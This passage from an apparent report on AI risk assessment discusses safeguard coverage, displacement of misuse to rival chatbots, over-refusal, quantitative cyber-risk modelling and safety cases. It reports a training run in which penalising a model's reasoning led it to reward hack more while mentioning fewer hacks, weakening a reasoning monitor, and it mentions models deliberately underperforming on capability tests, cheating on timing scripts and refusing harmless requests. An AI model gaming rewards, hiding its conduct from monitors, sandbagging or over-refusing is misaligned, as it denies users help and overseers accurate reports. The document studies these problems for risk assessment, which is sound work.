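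An assessor also needs to know which requests the safeguards cover. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates coverage and robustness to attack separately. If a filter covers 90 per cent of dangerous requests and fails on 5 per cent of the requests it covers, its total failure rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 per cent. An assessor who used only the robustness figure would underestimate the scenario's likelihood by a factor of almost three.

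In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's results concern residual risk. They don't show how much risk the safeguards removed, because measuring that requires running the same attacks on the same model with its safeguards off. Two models might both fail 5 per cent of the time, one because it has an excellent filter and the other because it lacks the chemistry knowledge to be much help. Usually only the developer can run the attacks both with and without safeguards.

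### Harm that moves elsewhere

A safeguard can reduce the harm done with one system by much more than it reduces the total harm. Suppose the developer improves its filter until it fails only 2 per cent of the time, which lowers the hospital attack from risk level 5 to level 3. Half of the groups that the filter blocks then get the help they want from an equally capable rival chatbot.

| | Old filter | New filter |
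|---|---|---|
| Group gets help from this chatbot | 30% | 2% |
| Group gets help from the rival instead | 35% | 49% |
| Group gets help from either | 65% | 51% |
| Likelihood of an attack with either chatbot's help | 0.0026 | 0.0020 |

The likelihood of an attack with this chatbot's help falls by a factor of 15, but the risk to hospitals falls by only about a fifth and stays at level 5. The developer can say that its product has become much safer, but a health ministry would want to know how much the risk to hospitals has fallen.

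Displacement is a realistic concern because safeguards vary so much. In FAR.AI's test, an attacker who failed with two of the models could have moved to either of the others for less than $300. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and remove the filters by running them on their own computers. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how AI models behave as autonomous agents. Behavior as an agent is different from resistance to misuse, but the result suggests that the gap in safety isn't limited to refusals.

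One remedy is to raise the standard for all developers at once. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard consisting only of defences developers already use in their products. If the rival chatbot adopted a filter that also failed 2 per cent of the time, and blocked groups had nowhere else to get help, a group's chance of getting help from either chatbot would fall to about 4 per cent.

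Misusers can also adapt without switching to another AI system. A filter that fails 2 per cent of the time at release may fail much more often once people share ways to get around it. If it failed 30 per cent of the time, the hospital attack would return to level 5, even though the developer had changed nothing. A residual risk level should therefore include the date of the safeguard tests it is based on, and testers should repeat those tests with new attacks.

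### Risks that a mitigation creates

Safeguards can themselves cause harm. The most common example is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A model that refused every request might look safe, but it would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

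Over-refusal can cancel a safeguard's benefit even in the scenario the safeguard is meant to prevent. Suppose a stricter filter fails 20 per cent of the time instead of 30, but also refuses to help hospital staff find and fix flaws in their own software, which raises the chance of mass deaths after a successful request from 0.1 to 0.15. The likelihood is then 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.0012, the same as before. An assessor who changed only the filter's failure rate would report a drop to level 4.

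A mitigation can also make a problem harder to see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results from Google's safety report:

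| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

With the penalty in place, the model took more shortcuts and mentioned a smaller share of them. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, so anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned grew from about 11 to about 46.

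The error would carry over into a risk level. For example, a scenario that depends on reward hacking, with a likelihood of 0.02 and a severity of HSL-3, is at level 6. An assessor who reduced the likelihood by 61 per cent would get 0.0078 and level 5. Raising the likelihood by 26 per cent, in line with the signs of hacking, would give 0.025 and leave the scenario at level 6.

The penalty would also have weakened a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Even if it caught every shortcut mentioned there, the monitor would have missed 11.2 per cent of hacks at the start of the run and 36.4 per cent at the end. A developer would have been badly wrong to count the penalty and the monitor as independent safeguards. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures could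 be quite different for a model in use.

### Finding out what caused a change

Google's figures compare the start of a training run with the end, but the penalty is not the only thing that can change a model's behaviour during training. Google therefore also looked at a comparable run with "thought visibility" removed, which presumably means that the model's reasoning no longer affected its grade. In that run, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in open discussion. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 per cent rise in signs of hacking, because models can get better at finding shortcuts as they train even without a penalty on their reasoning.

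The Google DeepMind paper *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes Gemini's safety behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example responses. Its measures include how often the model refuses harmless prompts that look harmful, and how often it cheats when asked to improve a program whose timing script it can't edit. A developer that credits the wrong stage of training might cut back the one that keeps its model safe.

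The researchers also ran automated graders on 50,000 anonymised user prompts, and they warn that many of the problems flagged are probably false alarms. False alarms can make a successful mitigation look weak. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of conversations and the grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, the measured rate is about 3 per cent. A mitigation that halves the real rate lowers the measured rate only to about 2.5 per cent, a cut of about a sixth.

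After release, the simplest evidence is a before-and-after comparison, but it can easily overstate a safeguard's effect. Suppose a developer installs a filter, and successful misuse falls from 40 to 20 cases per million conversations. In a similar product without the filter, it falls from 40 to 25 over the same period, because the police have broken up a large criminal group. The filter's effect is then the drop from 25 to 20, a cut of 20 per cent rather than 50.

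A developer can control for outside events like this by applying the filter to a random half of its accounts, because the events affect both halves. But misusers can distort the result by moving between the halves. If each half starts with 20 misusers, and 10 of those who meet the filter open new accounts in the unfiltered half, the filtered half ends up with 10 misusers and the unfiltered half with 30. The filter seems to have cut misuse by two thirds, although there are still 40 misusers in total.

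Leaving half the accounts without protection against a serious danger would also be hard to justify. Developers can avoid both problems by running the experiment on hired testers, randomly assigning each one to a version with or without the filter. They can also have the filter record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything, before it goes into use. This shows how many dangerous requests it detects, but not how people would react to a refusal.

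None of these experiments can directly measure the effect on the worst harms, because these are too rare. By the estimates above, the hospital attack would happen about once every 250 years without the original filter and about once every 830 years with it. An experiment with testers can show that the filter fails 30 per cent of the time, but assessors would still have to judge how likely a group is to try the attack and how likely people are to die if the filter fails.

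## Probability models and structured arguments as alternatives

A risk level discards most of the detail in the estimates behind it. Assessors could instead compare the estimates as probabilities, along with their uncertainty, or explain in writing why they think a system is safe enough.

### From a scenario to a range of losses

The research organisation SaferAI has developed a full probability method for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025, describes it, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company through its website, steals and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom. The method has six steps:

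1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, and keep a representative few.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of gangs, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is a chain of smaller steps, such as getting in and moving through the network.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
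4. Choose indicators of AI ability. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers.

For the ransomware scenario, step 3 gives 10 gangs × 200 attempts × a 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

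That product doesn't show how wrong each factor might be. Experts therefore give a lowest plausible value, a best guess, a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. A computer fits a probability distribution to each set of answers. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing one random value for each factor, multiplying the values, and repeating this 100,000 times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the result is.

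A Bayesian network records which factors depend on which. It is a diagram with a node for each factor and arrows between them. In the ransomware network, arrows run from the hacking benchmarks to the factors, so a better score can change several factors at once. Where an attack needs every step to succeed, the computer multiplies their chances, as in the hospital attack. Where either of two independent routes is enough, it uses

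P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

If a gang can break in by phishing 30 per cent of the time and through a software flaw 40 per cent of the time, and the two methods succeed independently, a gang that tries both will get in 58 per cent of the time.

### What the cyber models found

These are the estimates of yearly damage from the ransomware scenario:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
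|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

The experts behind this table were simulated. Nine human experts worked on the ransomware scenario, but Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists to cover all nine scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such differences compound, because halving the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage cuts the total to an eighth. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by much more than the simulated experts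 did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

In seven of the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI raised the expected damage. It lowered it for espionage by elite state hackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from the statistics. For quantities, the fitted distribution has a mean of

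(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6.

If an expert's best guess is 2 and the range runs from 1 to 9, the mean of the distribution is 3. If the expert keeps the best guess at 2 but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the mean falls to 2. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the estimates for a world without AI, so the expected damage could fall even when their best guesses hadn't. In the same way, a new version of a chatbot could look safer than the old one just because the assessors felt more certain about it.

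Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but think the results can help with setting priorities.

Scoring attacks one at a time would leave out some of the damage in these models. A single ransomware attack costs about $0.8 million, below the $10 million at which the severity scale in PRA for AI starts, but about 128 successful attacks a year add up to over $100 million. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* similarly criticizes companies' safety frameworks for typically focusing on single large events, when cybercrime does its harm through many small ones. If a team instead scored the yearly total as one near-certain harm, the most likely figures would put both rows of the table at level 4, even though the second total is almost twice the first.

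A probability model can also give the chance that losses exceed a stated amount, which may be more useful to a decision maker than an average. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does this for worms (self-spreading programs) that destroy data. In a 2025 pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026. Their median estimate was about three times as high when they assumed that AI that lets moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits was widely available.

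### Two versions with the same level

Suppose the chatbot's second version is better at guiding an attacker through a hospital network, so the chance of mass deaths once the filter fails rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the probabilities of the other steps stay the same, the likelihood of the hospital attack rises from 0.0012 to 0.0036. Both figures are in LL-6, so both versions are at level 5.

The 0.1 and the 0.3 come from separate small trials on a mock network, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The chance that an extortion group tries, 0.05, could be wrong by a factor of five. If these are 90 per cent intervals and the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

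| | Best estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 to 0.008 |
| Version 2 | 0.0036 | 0.0005 to 0.025 |
| Version 2 ÷ version 1 | 3 | 0.6 to 14 |

Uncertainty about the extortion groups widens the first two intervals but not the third, because the same groups would be using either version. The simulation therefore has to use the same random draw of the groups for both versions. With separate draws, the interval for the ratio would run from 0.2 to 47.

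Even the correct interval includes 1, so version 2 may be no more dangerous than version 1, although there is about an 88 per cent chance that it is more dangerous. A cautious developer might delay the release on those odds, but neither the levels nor the ratio establishes which version is more dangerous. If larger trials narrowed both estimates to within a factor of two and the ratio was still 3, its interval would run from 1.1 to 8, which would settle the comparison because it excludes 1.

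### Objections to the numbers

Probability models often have little reliable data to draw on. Murray and colleagues found figures for the average ransom payment ranging from $106,000 to $3.9 million, partly because the sources cover different years and sizes of company. One survey implied that at least 56 per cent of victims pay, while two other sources gave a figure of about 30 per cent. Success rates are also hard to estimate because criminals don't publish their failures. But assessors who choose a band have the same poor data, and a wide interval at least shows readers how uncertain the estimate is.

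Much of the rest is expert judgement, which varies between experts as much here as it does for levels. One of the nine human experts gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every task in a benchmark, however hard. Review can catch some errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real mistakes.

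A deeper objection is that breaking a risk into steps may make the total less accurate. One reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's online summary of its work, argued in the comments that it would be better to show experts the AI model and ask them directly how much damage it will do. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. An expert can allow for these responses when judging the total, but SaferAI's models treat the number of attacks and the chance of success as independent and hold defences constant.

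SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. It also cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. The commenter answered that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with how the steps are combined, so their agreement on the steps hides the real dispute. SaferAI hasn't yet compared the two approaches but would like to.

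The commenter has a good case where the total matters. But steps have an advantage for comparing two versions or judging a filter, because shared errors cancel out of the ratio.

Cost is a more practical problem. One scenario with human experts took SaferAI eight weeks and $10,000, so a developer with 50 scenarios would need $500,000. Once the experts have linked benchmark results to risk, however, the developer can look up each new version's score without asking them again, which would make tracking versions much cheaper as long as the benchmarks remain informative. The commenter doubted that benchmark scores are much use for judging the potential impact of a model like Claude Mythos Preview, and SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks is probably its main limitation. Simulated experts are cheaper still, but they sometimes predicted less risk from an AI model that could solve harder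 tasks, which would make a more capable version look safer.

False precision is another problem. An appendix to the cyber study gives the 5th percentile for ransomware damage as 8803585.3608 dollars. Rounding would remove the excess digits, but readers may still take the interval too literally. It covers only the experts' uncertainty about average damage in the modelled scenario, so it may understate rare, enormous losses and doesn't account for kinds of attack that nobody modelled.

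SaferAI's cyber models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, so they don't yet measure whether a developer's filter works. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards. The nine scenarios also don't add up to a total for all cyber risk, so they can't replace a headline figure for a whole system.

### Safety cases

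In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support. For the chatbot, the main claim might be that the developer can sell it to the public without an unacceptable risk of a deadly attack on hospitals. The smaller claims might be:

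- The chatbot can't find a usable flaw in hospital software.
- If it could, the filter would block almost all requests for one.
- If a request got through, monitoring would reveal it in time to warn hospitals.

The argument would also have to address likely objections, such as that the chatbot deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both begun to work safety cases into their research and governance by late 2025.

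A safety case can reveal a difference between two systems with the same estimated likelihood of harm. For example, an early chatbot might have no filter and a 1 per cent chance of being able to find the flaw. The likelihood of the hospital attack is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.00005, which is level 3. A later version can certainly find the flaw, but has a filter that fails 1 per cent of the time. Its likelihood is 1 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005, also level 3. If someone stole both versions and ran them without filters, the early one would stay at level 3 and the later one would rise to level 5. The safety case for the early version would be that the chatbot can't help with the attack, while the case for the later version would be that the filter will stop it from helping.

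Nuclear regulators had to change their argument in a similar way. At first they held that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue that such an accident was unlikely enough, which required probabilities.

Each developer chooses its own main claim, setting and standard of "safe enough", which makes safety cases informative but hard to compare. If one developer argues that its system is incapable of causing harm and another argues that its safeguards prevent harm, a reader has no common unit for comparing the remaining risk. Two versions of one system are easier to compare, because the developer can keep the structure of the safety case and mark which claims have changed.

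Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims in a structured argument to estimate overall confidence in its conclusion. If the argument needs ten independent claims and each is 99 per cent certain, the conclusion is only about 90 per cent certain. Raising that to 99 per cent requires each claim to be about 99.9 per cent certain. In practice, the claims are rarely independent.

A developer can use a safety case and a probability model together. The model could serve as evidence for the claim that an attack is unlikely, and the safety case could explain why the model covers the right scenarios.

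### How far to quantify

SaferAI wants regulators to set thresholds in terms of harm, as they do in older industries. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. US nuclear regulators set a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. With such a threshold, a regulator can ask whether a mitigation is sufficient, and a company can't easily reinterpret the limit when it becomes inconvenient. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that AI developers' cyber thresholds refer to similar abilities, such as discovering unknown software flaws, but generally include no explicit probabilities. It proposes using Bayesian networks to help estimate them. The Oxford memo on risk tiers also favors quantities where they are available.

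SaferAI responds to the objection that this is premature by citing the history of the 1975 reactor study. One of the study's advisers asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study was flawed, but critics could correct its assumptions because it stated them explicitly.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because they avoid false precision, and SaferAI's own results partly support this view. The ransomware interval spans a factor of 200, about as much as a typical cell of the PRA for AI table, so a cell may be as precise as the evidence allows for the absolute size of a risk. The argument is weaker for ratios, such as how much a filter cuts successful requests. Testers can measure that reduction far more precisely than anyone can estimate the number of extortion groups, and converting the result to a level loses that precision.

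Some harms may suit neither approach. SaferAI's method needs someone or something that acts, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. A campaign to manipulate voters might qualify, but a slow loss of trust in public information has no starting event and no agreed unit of measurement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does not claim to cover bias or disruption of the labour market. PRA for AI can place such harms in a severity band by description, but choosing the band is still difficult.

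A hiring system that unlawfully rejects disabled applicants might do little economic damage, so an assessor could give it a low risk level. Anyone who regards rights as limits on what a company may do, rather than as something to weigh against benefits, will think the assessor should have asked whether the system violates them. A written argument about whether the system complies with the law would be more useful than a better estimate of the damage.

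### Reporting a level with the evidence behind it

Developers don't have to choose one format. For the second version of the chatbot, a report on the hospital attack could include all of this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | 5 (LL-6, HSL-3), plausibly 4 to 6 |
| Likelihood within a year | 0.0036 (90 per cent interval 0.0005 to 0.025) |
| Expected deaths | 3.6 (0.5 to 25) |
| Ratio to version 1 | 3 (0.6 to 14), with an 88 per cent chance that version 2 is riskier |
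| Effect of the filter | Cuts the likelihood by a factor of 3.3 |
| Main reason for the change | Better guidance through hospital networks, from two small trials |
| What the result depends on | The filter stays on, and the chatbot has no internet access |

Someone sorting hundreds of scenarios can use the first row. A safety team deciding whether to release version 2 needs the ratio, and one deciding whether to keep the filter needs to know its effect. The last two rows form a short safety case and show when the other rows are out of date. Harms to rights or public information could have their own written entry, without a number.

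A developer couldn't afford to have human experts do this for every scenario. It could instead give every scenario a risk level and a rough estimate, then build full probability models only for the few that could change a decision, such as those near a threshold or those that a new safeguard is supposed to affect.
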